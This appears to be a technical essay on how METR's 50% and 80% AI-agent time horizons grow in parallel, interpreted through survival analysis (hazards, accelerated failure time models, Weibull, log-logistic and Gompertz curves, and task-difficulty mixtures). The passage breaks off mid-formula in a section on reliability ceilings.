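# What parallel trends in 50% and 80% time horizons reveal about how AI agents fail

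## What is a success-rate horizon, and when do two horizons grow in parallel?

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands, see the results and continue over many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length means the working time a skilled person needs for the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests such agents, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's main figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks. METR found that the two horizons grew at nearly identical rates from 2019 to 2025. That agreement limits the ways in which an agent's chance of success can fall as tasks get longer, so it is indirect evidence of how agents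 fail.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the source of the original measurement, used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a nominal length of eight hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia counts as a one-minute task, while writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide, takes 56 minutes.

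These lengths are the tasks' human times, most of which METR measured by timing people. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average for the longer tasks and used its own staff for the shortest. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. This is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The timing took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. The researchers relied on estimates for 21 of the HCAST tasks because they had no usable timings for them.

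Each agent then attempts the same tasks several times, with about eight runs per task in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. A program scores every run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, such as how far the agent reduced a model's error, METR sets the passing threshold at human performance, so partial progress usually counts as failure. The tasks range in length from a second to many hours of human time. METR fits a smooth falling curve to each agent's passes and fails, using a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%.

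The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, which serves as a measure of the task's size. Many readers mistake them for the time an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent's running time is a different quantity, which METR does not report. Combining separate short tasks also does not make a long one. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes the next fault.

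### Survival functions, hazards and quantiles

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, such as patients, machine parts or radioactive atoms. The survival function S(t) is the probability that something has not failed by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies survival analysis to METR's data by treating the agent's success curve as a survival function, where S(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a human t minutes. It is as if each attempt had a random failure time, measured in minutes of human work, and succeeded if the task ended before then.

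A horizon is then a quantile of the failure times, meaning the value below which a given share of them falls. T_p denotes the horizon at success rate p, the human time that satisfies S(T_p) = p, so a share 1 − p of failure times lies below it. T50, the 50% horizon, is therefore the median failure time, and T80 is the time by which a fifth of attempts have failed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the strongest in the 2025 paper, T50 was 59 minutes and T80 was about 15. These two horizons fix two points on the curve but don't determine its shape near the top, at 95% or 99%, or below 50%.

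The hazard is the rate at which attempts fail at a given point, among those that have not already failed. Suppose that 100 attempts start, 80 have not failed after 15 minutes of human time, and 78 have not failed after 16. The hazard during that minute is 2 out of 80, or 2.5% per minute, although only 2% of the original attempts failed in it. In terms of the survival function S(t), the hazard is −S′(t)/S(t). Each function determines the other, because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to t. In the simplest case the hazard is constant, as in radioactive decay, so every further minute of human time brings the same risk and the 50% horizon is a half-life. If the hazard falls as t increases, an attempt that is far along faces less risk per minute than one that has just begun.

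Survival curves can differ in scale and in shape. A change of scale stretches the whole curve along the time axis. If a new agent's curve were Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with the scale doubled, every horizon would double, so the curve would cross 80% at 30 minutes and 50% at 118. Stretching a curve doesn't change the ratio of T80 to T50, and on a logarithmic time axis it only shifts the curve sideways. The shape is how gradually the curve falls on that logarithmic axis. An agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 40 would have the same 50% horizon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a different shape, because its success rate would drop from 80% to 50% far more abruptly.

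These terms come from settings such as clinical trials, where doctors follow the same patient from week to week and record when death occurs. METR's data don't quite fit, because they show only whether an attempt at a task of fixed length passed or failed, not when it went wrong. As Zhao (2026) writes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, "Horizon data never observe a task at two lengths." To infer from the success curve how failure unfolds within a task, one has to add what Zhao calls a prefix assumption, that a task of t minutes behaves like the same failure process run for t minutes. The first ten minutes of an eight-hour task would then have to be exactly as hard as a ten-minute task. That could easily be false, since a large project may open with a design decision of a kind that no ten-minute task contains.

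The hazard calculated from a success curve is therefore primarily a property of a curve drawn across many different tasks. Horizons do not need the prefix assumption, because they are points on the curve, and we can compare how fast two of them move without assuming anything about what happens inside a task.

### What parallel growth means

A horizon T that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time, D, and its logarithm rises by the same amount every day. On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, it follows the straight line log₂ T = a + d/D, where d is the agent's release date in days and a is the starting level. Two horizons grow in parallel when they have the same D. Their lines then stay the same vertical distance apart. Because distance on a logarithmic axis represents a ratio, T80/T50, called the horizon ratio, stays constant. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 15/59, or about a quarter.

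Strictly parallel trends require the same ratio between the two horizons for every agent. If both trend lines come from ordinary regressions on the same agents and dates, the difference between their slopes is exactly the slope of the logarithm of the ratio against release date. Equal slopes therefore show only that the ratio has not drifted steadily up or down, and individual agents may still lie above or below the average. There is some sign of this variation in the 2025 paper, which describes 80% horizons as roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with a factor of four for its best model.

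The discussion started when Kwa and colleagues found, in the same paper, that the two horizons had grown at almost the same rate. Across 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days) and the 80% horizon every 213 days. They had calculated the 80% horizon to check that their choice of 50% did not drive the result, and one of the paper's main authors later called it "kind of an afterthought" in a note for METR. The author also cautioned in that note that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, because both come from one fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers.

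Taken at face value, the one-day gap between doubling times of 212 and 213 days is negligible. Six years at these rates is about ten doublings, or more than thousandfold growth, and over that span the gap would change the ratio between the two horizons by about 3%. If the 80% horizon had instead taken 240 days to double while the 50% horizon took 212, an 80% horizon that started at one quarter of the 50% horizon would be about one ninth of it after six years.

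### Equal growth, unequal level

Two horizons can grow in parallel and still be far apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is 59 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a gap of almost two doublings. If both horizons double every D days, that gap never closes, and the 80% horizon reaches any given length D × log₂(T50/T80) days after the 50% horizon does. With these figures, the delay is 419 days. Ord states the same result as a rule of thumb that an agent can do 80% of the time what an agent 14 months earlier could do half the time.

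Under parallel growth, agents do become more reliable on any particular task. Their chance of completing a 59-minute task rises from 50% to 80% in a little over a year. The range of task lengths between the 80% and 50% horizons shifts toward longer tasks and widens from 44 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 88 minutes after one doubling, while the ratio between the two horizons stays the same.

Growth rates are also much better known than levels. If METR had timed slower people and every human time came out twice as long, every horizon would double, but the doubling times and the horizon ratio would stay the same. Errors of this kind are large. On a small set of real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times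 through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, and they rose by 28 to 47% when the estimate included failed human attempts.

Errors that change with task length are more troublesome. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which the available data could not confirm or rule out. If such an error stretched the logarithmic time axis evenly, both growth rates would change by the same factor, so the lines would stay parallel, though their slope and the distance between them would change. An uneven distortion could disturb the parallel. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models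 and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost evenly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 50% horizon enters this easy range before the 80% horizon does, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon could dip for a while and recover even if the agents kept improving steadily.

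Parallel trends are useful for forecasting. The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate robustly, but a 50% chance of success is too low for much useful work. According to the note for METR, some tasks where failures are damaging and hard to spot would need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating. If the ratio between the two horizons stays constant, anyone can forecast the 80% horizon by dividing the 50% trend by a fixed factor. METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, although it lacks the tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

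## Which failure distributions make all horizons grow at the same rate?

All horizons grow at the same rate when agents' success curves have the same shape and differ only in scale. Many failure distributions allow this. The simplest has a constant hazard, while others have a rising or falling hazard.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

If the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model, the success curve is S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard per minute of human time. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes corresponds to a hazard of ln 2/59, or about 1.2% per minute. An agent with this hazard would complete a 10-minute task 89% of the time and six in a row 49% of the time, which is also its success rate on a single 60-minute task.

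Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If the subtasks are equally long and the agent has the same, independent chance of failing each one, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time* measures tasks in subtasks instead of minutes. Human time is then a rough count of the separate challenges in a task, and the hazard is the share of such challenges that the agent cannot yet meet. With a 2% chance of failure at each challenge, an agent would succeed half the time on tasks with about 34 of them.

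Solving S(T_p) = p gives the horizon at any success rate, T_p = −ln p/λ. The hazard cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so the horizon ratio is the same for every agent:

T80/T50 = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322.

As a rough check, an agent that completes one stretch of work 80% of the time completes three such stretches in a row 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon.

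Each horizon is a fixed number divided by the hazard rate λ, so if the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months. Ord offers this as an explanation of METR's nearly identical doubling times of 212 and 213 days. His model also fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate is 15 minutes, and Ord considers the difference within the noise. The model also implies that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, a little sooner than the 14 months he derived from METR's figures. An error in the ratio would not affect the equal growth rates.

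Ord plotted exponential curves next to METR's fitted curves for six agents. He judged that the two types of curve fit the data about equally well overall, with the exponential fitting better for some agents and METR's curve for others. He prefers the exponential because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two, though he did not run a formal comparison.

Human success rates don't fit the constant-hazard model well. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which understates the mismatch. He notes that pooling people of different ability could produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

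### Accelerated failure time

The argument about equal growth rates relies on only one feature of the constant-hazard model, that a single number multiplies every horizon. Survival analysts have a general model with this property, called the accelerated failure time (AFT) model. The name fits engineering experiments that make parts fail sooner. *The Statistical Analysis of Failure Time Data*, a standard textbook (Kalbfleisch and Prentice, 2002), describes one in which engineers ran motorettes, small test units for motor insulation, at high temperatures. At 220°C, five out of ten failed within 504 hours. At 150°C, none of the ten had failed after 8,064 hours. The engineers wanted to estimate lifetimes at the normal 130°C, which requires a rule for how temperature changes the distribution of failure times. The AFT model assumes that a change in temperature multiplies all failure times by one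 factor.

Applied to AI agents, the rule is that every agent's success curve is a single baseline curve S_0 stretched along the axis of human time:

S_j(t) = S_0(t/c_j),

where c_j is the stretch factor of agent j. If c_j is 2, the agent does as well on two-hour tasks as the baseline agent does on one-hour tasks, and as well on 20-minute tasks as the baseline agent does on 10-minute ones.

Parallel horizons follow from the accelerated failure time model. Write T_p,j for agent j's horizon at success rate p, and T_p,0 for the baseline agent's. By definition S_j(T_p,j) = p, so S_0(T_p,j/c_j) = p. The baseline curve equals p only at T_p,0, so T_p,j = c_j × T_p,0. Dividing an agent's horizon at p by its horizon at another success rate q cancels c_j and leaves T_p,0/T_q,0, which is the same for all agents. Reeder, Lee and Haneuse (2023) give the same derivation for patients in *Characterizing Quantile-varying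 Covariate Effects under the Accelerated Failure Time Model* and stress that the factor depends neither on p nor on the form of S_0. They call the common effect across quantiles the model's central feature and cite a 1992 article by the statistician L. J. Wei for its interpretation in terms of quantiles.

The converse also holds. Suppose the ratio of the horizons at any two success rates is the same for all agents. Choose a baseline agent and let c_j be agent j's 50% horizon divided by the baseline agent's. Since T_p/T50 is the same for both agents at every p, each of agent j's horizons is c_j times the baseline agent's horizon at the same success rate. If agent j has success rate p at task length t, then t = T_p,j = c_j × T_p,0, so the baseline agent has success rate p at length t/c_j. Therefore S_j(t) = S_0(t/c_j), which is the AFT model. Both directions assume that success falls continuously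 from 100% towards zero, so each horizon exists and has a single value.

Horizons at all success rates are therefore strictly parallel exactly when the success curves form an AFT family. The baseline curve need not follow any particular formula. It could fall steeply, level off and fall steeply again, provided that the level stretch moved to longer tasks as agents improved. If the level stretch stayed at the same task lengths for every agent, the horizons would not all be parallel. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time describes a fixed stretch of this kind, because it is a property of the tasks.

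The pace of improvement can also follow any pattern over time. Suppose agents have a constant hazard of 1.2% per minute, of which 0.2 percentage points come from faults that no new agent fixes. As developers remove the other faults, growth slows, and the 50% horizon levels off at 347 minutes and the 80% horizon at 112 minutes. The ratio between them stays at 0.322 throughout. Horizons grow exponentially only if the stretch factor does, and then they all have the same doubling time as that factor.

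The converse requires the ratios between all horizons to stay constant, but METR's comparison covers only two success rates and therefore one ratio, T80/T50. Even if that ratio is constant, all the others can change. Suppose that an older agent has a Weibull success curve with κ = 0.82 and a newer one has a log-logistic curve with β = 1 (both families appear in the table below). Each agent's 80% horizon is one quarter as long as its 50% horizon, so the 50% and 80% trends are parallel. But the 20% horizon is 2.8 times the 50% horizon for the older agent and 4 times for the newer one. If the 50% and 80% horizons double between the two agents, the 20% horizon nearly triples.

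On METR's fitted logistic curves, the slope β alone sets the ratio between any two horizons. If T80/T50 is constant, β is constant, and so is every other ratio. An independent test at a third success rate would therefore need an estimate that does not assume a logistic shape.

Reeder and colleagues also describe what happens when the rule fails. They use a more general model, from Cox and Oakes's 1984 book *Analysis of Survival Data*, that replaces t/c_j with any increasing function of t, so the stretch can differ along the curve. In one of their examples, a treatment multiplies the time by which 25% of patients have died by 1.25 and the time by which 75% have died by 2. For AI agents, this would mean that the 75% horizon grows by a quarter while the 25% horizon doubles. In another example, the factors are 1.65 and 0.9, so the two survival curves cross. A new agent with this pattern would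 be more reliable than its predecessor on short tasks and less reliable on long ones.

### Four families with a fixed shape

Many standard failure distributions have horizons of the form

ln T_p = μ + σz_p.

Here μ is the agent's position on the logarithmic time axis, σ sets the spread of its failure times on that axis, and z_p depends only on the success rate and the family. Subtracting ln T50 from ln T80 gives ln(T80/T50) = σ(z_80 − z_50). The ratio doesn't depend on μ, so agents that differ only in μ have parallel horizons, whatever the family. If σ differs between agents, the ratio differs too, and the success curves cross, as *Semiparametric multi-parameter regression survival modelling* (2019) derives.

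For the Weibull distribution, z_p = ln(−ln p) and σ = 1/κ. The difference z_80 − z_50 is ln(0.223/0.693) = ln 0.322, so the horizon ratio is 0.322^(1/κ). The exponential is the case κ = 1. For the log-logistic distribution, z_p = ln((1 − p)/p) and σ = 1/β. This z_p is ln(0.2/0.8) = −ln 4 at 80% success and zero at 50%, so the ratio is 4^(−1/β). For the lognormal distribution, z_p is the point on a standard normal curve with a share 1 − p of the area to its left. This is −0.84 at 80% and zero at 50%, so the ratio is exp(−0.84σ).

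| Family | Success curve S(t) | T80/T50 | Examples | Hazard as human time increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−t/c) | 0.322 | always 0.322 | constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/c)^κ) | 0.322^(1/κ) | κ = 0.6: 0.15; κ = 0.8: 0.24; κ = 2: 0.57 | falls if κ < 1, rises if κ > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/c)^β) | 4^(−1/β) | β = 0.6: 0.10; β = 1: 0.25; β = 2: 0.50 | falls if β ≤ 1; rises, then falls if β > 1 |
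| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | exp(−0.84σ) | σ = 1: 0.43; σ = 1.65: 0.25; σ = 2: 0.19 | rises from zero, then falls |

(Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.)

The hazards behind these ratios differ a great deal. A Weibull hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so each doubling of t doubles the hazard when κ = 2 and cuts it by about a quarter when κ = 0.6. The log-logistic hazard with β = 1 is 1/(c + t), where c is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 59-minute horizon would start with a hazard of 1.7% per minute, which would fall by half after 59 minutes. A lognormal hazard always rises from zero to a peak and then falls, but the peak can come so early that the hazard falls over nearly the whole range of task lengths.

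All four families give exactly parallel trends as long as the shape is the same for every agent. The existence of parallel trends is therefore not evidence for a constant hazard over a falling or rising one. More elaborate distributions, such as the generalised gamma, also give constant horizon ratios when their shape parameters are the same for every agent. The generalised gamma has two shape parameters and includes the exponential, Weibull and gamma distributions as special cases, with the lognormal as a limit (Rodríguez, 2001, *Parametric Survival Models*, Princeton lecture notes).

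The size of the ratio is more informative than its constancy, but it only tests the exponential, which requires a ratio of exactly 0.322. The other three families can each match any ratio between 0 and 1 with some choice of shape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, fit a Weibull curve with κ = 0.83, a log-logistic curve with β = 1.01 and a lognormal curve with σ = 1.63. The curves agree exactly at 80% and 50% but diverge on longer tasks. The Weibull curve falls to 20% success at 163 minutes, and the other two at 232. At four hours, the Weibull hazard is 0.76% per minute, more than twice the log-logistic (0.34%) or lognormal (0.36%) hazard. The Weibull hazard falls from the start, whereas the log-logistic hazard first rises for a little under a minute and the lognormal hazard for about five minutes.

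METR fits a log-logistic curve to each agent with a separate β, so the choice of curve doesn't force the horizons to grow in parallel. But because all the curves are log-logistic, METR's analysis cannot distinguish agents whose failures follow that distribution from agents whose failures follow another, such as a Weibull.

### Lower hazards and better odds

Besides stretching its success curve, a developer might improve an agent by halving its chance of going wrong at every step of a task. This fits a proportional hazards model, in which one agent's hazard is a constant multiple of another's throughout the task. In Ord's account the two kinds of improvement are the same, because the hazard is constant and halving it doubles every horizon. When the hazard varies during a task, they usually differ.

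When agent j's curve is a copy of the baseline agent's stretched by a factor c, its hazard at t is the baseline agent's hazard at t/c, divided by c. Rodríguez compares this to dog years. A subject that ages twice as fast as a reference subject has, at any age, double the risk of a reference subject twice as old. An agent with a doubled scale instead ages half as fast, so its hazard at two hours is half the old agent's hazard at one hour. How this compares with the old agent's hazard at two hours depends on the shape of the distribution. For example, if the hazard is log-logistic, 1/(h + t), and the 50% horizon h grows from 59 to 118 minutes, all horizons double, but the hazard halves for the very shortest tasks, falls by a third at 59 minutes and falls by only 8% at ten hours.

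Under proportional hazards, halving the hazard everywhere halves the accumulated hazard, so each success probability rises to its square root. The new agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks where the old agent succeeded 25% of the time, and 80% of the time on tasks where the old agent succeeded 64% of the time. The new 50% horizon is therefore the old 25% horizon, and the new 80% horizon is the old 64% horizon. Whether both horizons have grown by the same factor depends on the shape of the old agent's success curve.

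Improvement could also lower the odds of failure, which are the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. In a proportional odds model, one agent's odds are a constant multiple of another's at every task length. If a new agent halves the odds of failure, the success rate rises from one third to 50% on some tasks and from two thirds to 80% on others. The table below gives the growth of the 50% and 80% horizons under each kind of improvement.

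| Old agent's curve | Scale doubles: T50, T80 | Hazard halves: T50, T80 | Odds of failure halve: T50, T80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ×2, ×2 | ×2, ×2 | ×1.58, ×1.82 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | ×2, ×2 | ×3.17, ×3.17 | ×2.15, ×2.71 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | ×2, ×2 | ×3, ×2.25 | ×2, ×2 |

Doubling the time scale doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons, so they stay parallel. Halving the hazard also keeps them parallel for the exponential and Weibull curves, but for the log-logistic curve the 50% horizon grows by a larger factor than the 80% horizon. Halving the odds of failure keeps the log-logistic horizons parallel, but for the exponential and Weibull curves the 80% horizon grows by a larger factor.

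The Weibull is the only family in which proportional hazards and AFT coincide, and Rodríguez gives a short proof. Suppose that stretching a curve by any factor c multiplies its hazard by the same number at every point. Stretching twice multiplies the hazard twice, so the number must be a power of c, say c^(−κ). The stretched curve's hazard at t is h(t/c)/c, so at t = c we have h(1)/c = c^(−κ)h(c). Solving for h(c) gives h(1)c^(κ−1), which is the Weibull hazard. The same argument applied to the odds of failure shows that they must be proportional to t^β, so the log-logistic is the only family in which proportional odds and AFT coincide.

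Even for Weibull curves, the hazard and the horizons change by different factors. *Parametric Survival Regression* (Rocke, 2024) shows that multiplying a Weibull hazard by θ has the same effect as speeding up time by a factor of θ^(1/κ). Halving the hazard therefore multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is 3.17 when κ = 0.6 and 1.41 when κ = 2.

This distinction affects estimates of how fast agents are becoming less error-prone. The forum post on time horizons treats METR's trend as equivalent to an exponentially shrinking hazard. That is correct if the hazard is constant within a task, in which case it halves every 212 days as horizons double. If κ is 0.6, the same horizon trend requires the hazard at a given point in a task to halve only every 353 days.

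Parallel trends can narrow down the failure distribution if there is independent reason to believe that agents improve in a particular way. Suppose horizons at all success rates grow in parallel. If new agents cut the hazard by the same factor at every task length, the success curves must be Weibull curves. If they instead cut the odds of failure by the same factor at every task length, the curves must be log-logistic. Horizon data alone don't establish either kind of improvement, and parallel trends at 50% and 80% don't establish that trends are parallel at every success rate, as the argument requires.

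### A hazard that breaks the parallel

The Gompertz distribution shows how steady improvement can fail to produce parallel trends. Its hazard is a·e^(bt), which starts at a and grows exponentially as t increases. Rodríguez (2018), in *Survival Analysis*, notes that it describes adult mortality in developed countries remarkably well. For an AI agent it would mean that trouble builds on itself, with every hour of human time multiplying the risk by the same factor. The horizons are

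T_p = (1/b) × ln(1 + b(−ln p)/a).

Let b be 1 per hour for every agent, so that the hazard grows 2.7-fold with each hour of human time. Agents improve only by lowering a, the hazard at the start of a task. This is a proportional hazards model, since a lower a reduces the hazard by the same factor at every point.

| Starting hazard a, per hour | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
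| 1 | 12 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 70 minutes | 124 minutes | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 189 minutes | 255 minutes | 0.74 |

As the starting hazard a falls from 1 to 0.01, the 50% horizon grows about 8-fold and the 80% horizon about 16-fold. If the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days on average over this period, the 80% horizon would have doubled every 161 days. On a logarithmic plot, the 80% line would climb towards the 50% line. Once a is small, each further halving adds about 42 minutes to both horizons, so the gap between them stays close to 68 minutes. Parallel growth would instead multiply both horizons by the same factor. If a kept falling exponentially over time, both horizons would grow only linearly.

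This result arises because b sets a fixed interval of human time, one hour, over which the Gompertz hazard grows 2.7-fold, and in this example that interval stays the same as agents improve. A rising hazard alone is not enough, since a Weibull hazard with κ = 2 also rises and its horizons stay exactly parallel. There would also be a fixed time scale if every generation of agents tended to lose track of its work at around four hours of human time, whatever else had improved. As agents got better at everything before that point, both horizons would end up close together, just short of four hours.

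Agents with Gompertz hazards can have parallel horizons if b falls in proportion to a. Rodríguez points out that multiplying a Gompertz hazard by a constant and stretching its time axis produce different Gompertz curves. Multiplying the hazard changes only a, while stretching the axis divides both a and b by the stretch factor. For both horizons to double, a new agent's hazard would have to start at half its predecessor's and grow by the same factor in two hours as its predecessor's did in one.

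## What happens when tasks differ in difficulty?

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon has a better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a worse chance on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each of the mixed tasks were exactly 50%, then after failing once on a task picked at random from this range, it would succeed on a second attempt at the same task only one time in six.

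These thirds are based on little data. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025. Eight runs per task are also too few to establish that an agent always succeeds, since an agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass all eight about two-thirds of the time. But the pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data are either all passes or all fails. If an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length, the figure would be about 60%.

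The success curve is therefore an average over tasks of unequal difficulty, which statisticians call a mixture. If a share w_i of the tasks belongs to group i, and S_i,j(t) is agent j's success curve on that group, the overall curve is

S_j(t) = w_1 S_1,j(t) + w_2 S_2,j(t) + …

A group can be a type of work, such as cybersecurity, or all tasks that are equally hard for their length. In survival analysis, an unobserved multiplier on the hazard is called frailty, so a task that is unusually hard for its length has high frailty.

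### When a mixture keeps the horizons parallel

Suppose a new agent stretches its predecessor's curve by the same factor c in every group, and the shares w_i stay the same. Each S_i(t) becomes S_i(t/c), so the overall curve S(t) becomes S(t/c). This is the accelerated failure time model again, and the horizon at every success rate grows by a factor of c. This holds even if the groups have different horizons and differently shaped curves.

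In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Yet METR found similar exponential trends across domains. If the growth rates were exactly equal, a suite that combined both kinds of task in fixed proportions would still have parallel trends in its 50% and 80% horizons.

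Mixing tasks of different difficulty changes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon (T80/T50). With a constant hazard, this ratio is 0.322. If the mean failure time is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, the ratio is 0.22, even though the hazard is constant within each group. The ratio stays at 0.22 as long as the mean failure times of both groups grow by the same factor.

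Medical statisticians face the same problem when they cannot observe everything that affects a patient's survival. Crowther, Royston and Clements (2022), in *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model*, simulated subjects whose hazard depended on an exposure and a second risk factor. The exposure multiplied the hazard by 2.72, which in this simulation also meant that it shortened failure times by the same factor. When the researchers left out the second factor, an accelerated failure time model still gave an estimate of about 2.62, but a proportional hazards model gave 1.94. Even the accelerated failure time model was inaccurate when the omitted factor was correlated with the exposure, and a correlation of only 0.1 raised its estimate to about 3.59.

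For AI agents, such a correlation would arise if newer agents attempted a harder or easier selection of tasks than older ones. METR's current suite gives little room for this, since Zhao could use between 193 and 228 tasks for each agent, compared with 66 to 169 in the original suite. Nobody has to identify the hidden groups for the horizons to be parallel. That helps because frailty models can be unstable when they have to account for hidden differences in ordinary survival data, as Keiding, Andersen and Klein showed with a case study in *The role of frailty models and accelerated failure time models*.

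For the trends to stay parallel, the share of each kind of task must also be the same at every task length. Suppose all tasks under an hour are of one kind and all longer tasks are of another kind with four times the hazard. The hazard is constant within each kind, and new agents reduce both hazards by the same factor. Each horizon grows steadily until it reaches one hour, stays there until the hazards have fallen by a further factor of four, and then resumes its growth. The 50% horizon stalls first, so the 80% horizon catches up with it before falling behind again. The mix of tasks in METR's suite also varies somewhat with length, because its shortest tasks are single steps and many of its longest are machine learning research.

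### Uneven progress

Trends can also diverge because agents improve faster on some tasks than on others. Suppose two equally large groups of tasks each have a constant hazard and a mean failure time of one hour. New agents then raise the mean failure time to 16 hours on one group but do no better on the other. The overall success curve changes from exp(−t) to ½exp(−t/16) + ½exp(−t), with t in hours. The table also shows what happens if agents later make the same improvement on the second group.

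| Stage | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon | T80/T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at one hour | 13 minutes | 42 minutes | 1.6 hours | 0.32 |
| One group improves 16-fold | 28 minutes (×2.1) | 2.1 hours (×3.0) | 14.7 hours (×9.1) | 0.22 |
| The other group catches up | 3.6 hours (×7.7) | 11.1 hours (×5.3) | 25.8 hours (×1.8) | 0.32 |

(Growth factors are relative to the row above.)

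The 80% horizon depends mostly on the group that lags behind. Even if an agent never fails on the improved half of the tasks, it needs 60% success on the other half to reach 80% overall, and it achieves that only on tasks of up to 31 minutes. Further progress on the improved group therefore can't raise the 80% horizon above 31 minutes. The 20% horizon depends almost entirely on the improved group, where 40% success is enough to reach 20% overall, so it keeps growing as fast as that group's horizon. The 50% horizon has no upper limit but grows ever more slowly. Another 16-fold improvement on the same group would only double it, to 4.1 hours.

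Once the second group catches up, every horizon is 16 times its original length. The 50% and 80% horizons can therefore grow in parallel over several years even if progress favours one kind of task for a while and another kind later. Mildly uneven progress can also produce nearly parallel trends. If agents improve 16-fold on one group and eightfold on the other, the 80% horizon grows 10.8-fold and the 50% horizon 11.1-fold, a difference far too small to see in METR's data. Parallel trends are evidence against a large and lasting gap, in which agents keep improving on some tasks but remain unable to do a substantial share of the others.

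METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show an uneven jump of this kind. In a March note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the publicly available tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already mastered. Four of these were machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, on which the average success rate rose from 25% to about 97%. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's figures imply a smaller fall in the 80% horizon, from about 70 minutes to 51, as one would expect if the gains came mainly on long tasks of one type.

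Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The RE-Bench problems are optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation in general. Barry thought the episode mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can move one model's horizon, so it is weak evidence of a lasting divergence.

### Reliability ceilings

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. If some fixed share of attempts fails however short the task, the success curve starts below 100%. With a reliability ceiling r, it is

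S(t) = r × G(t/c),

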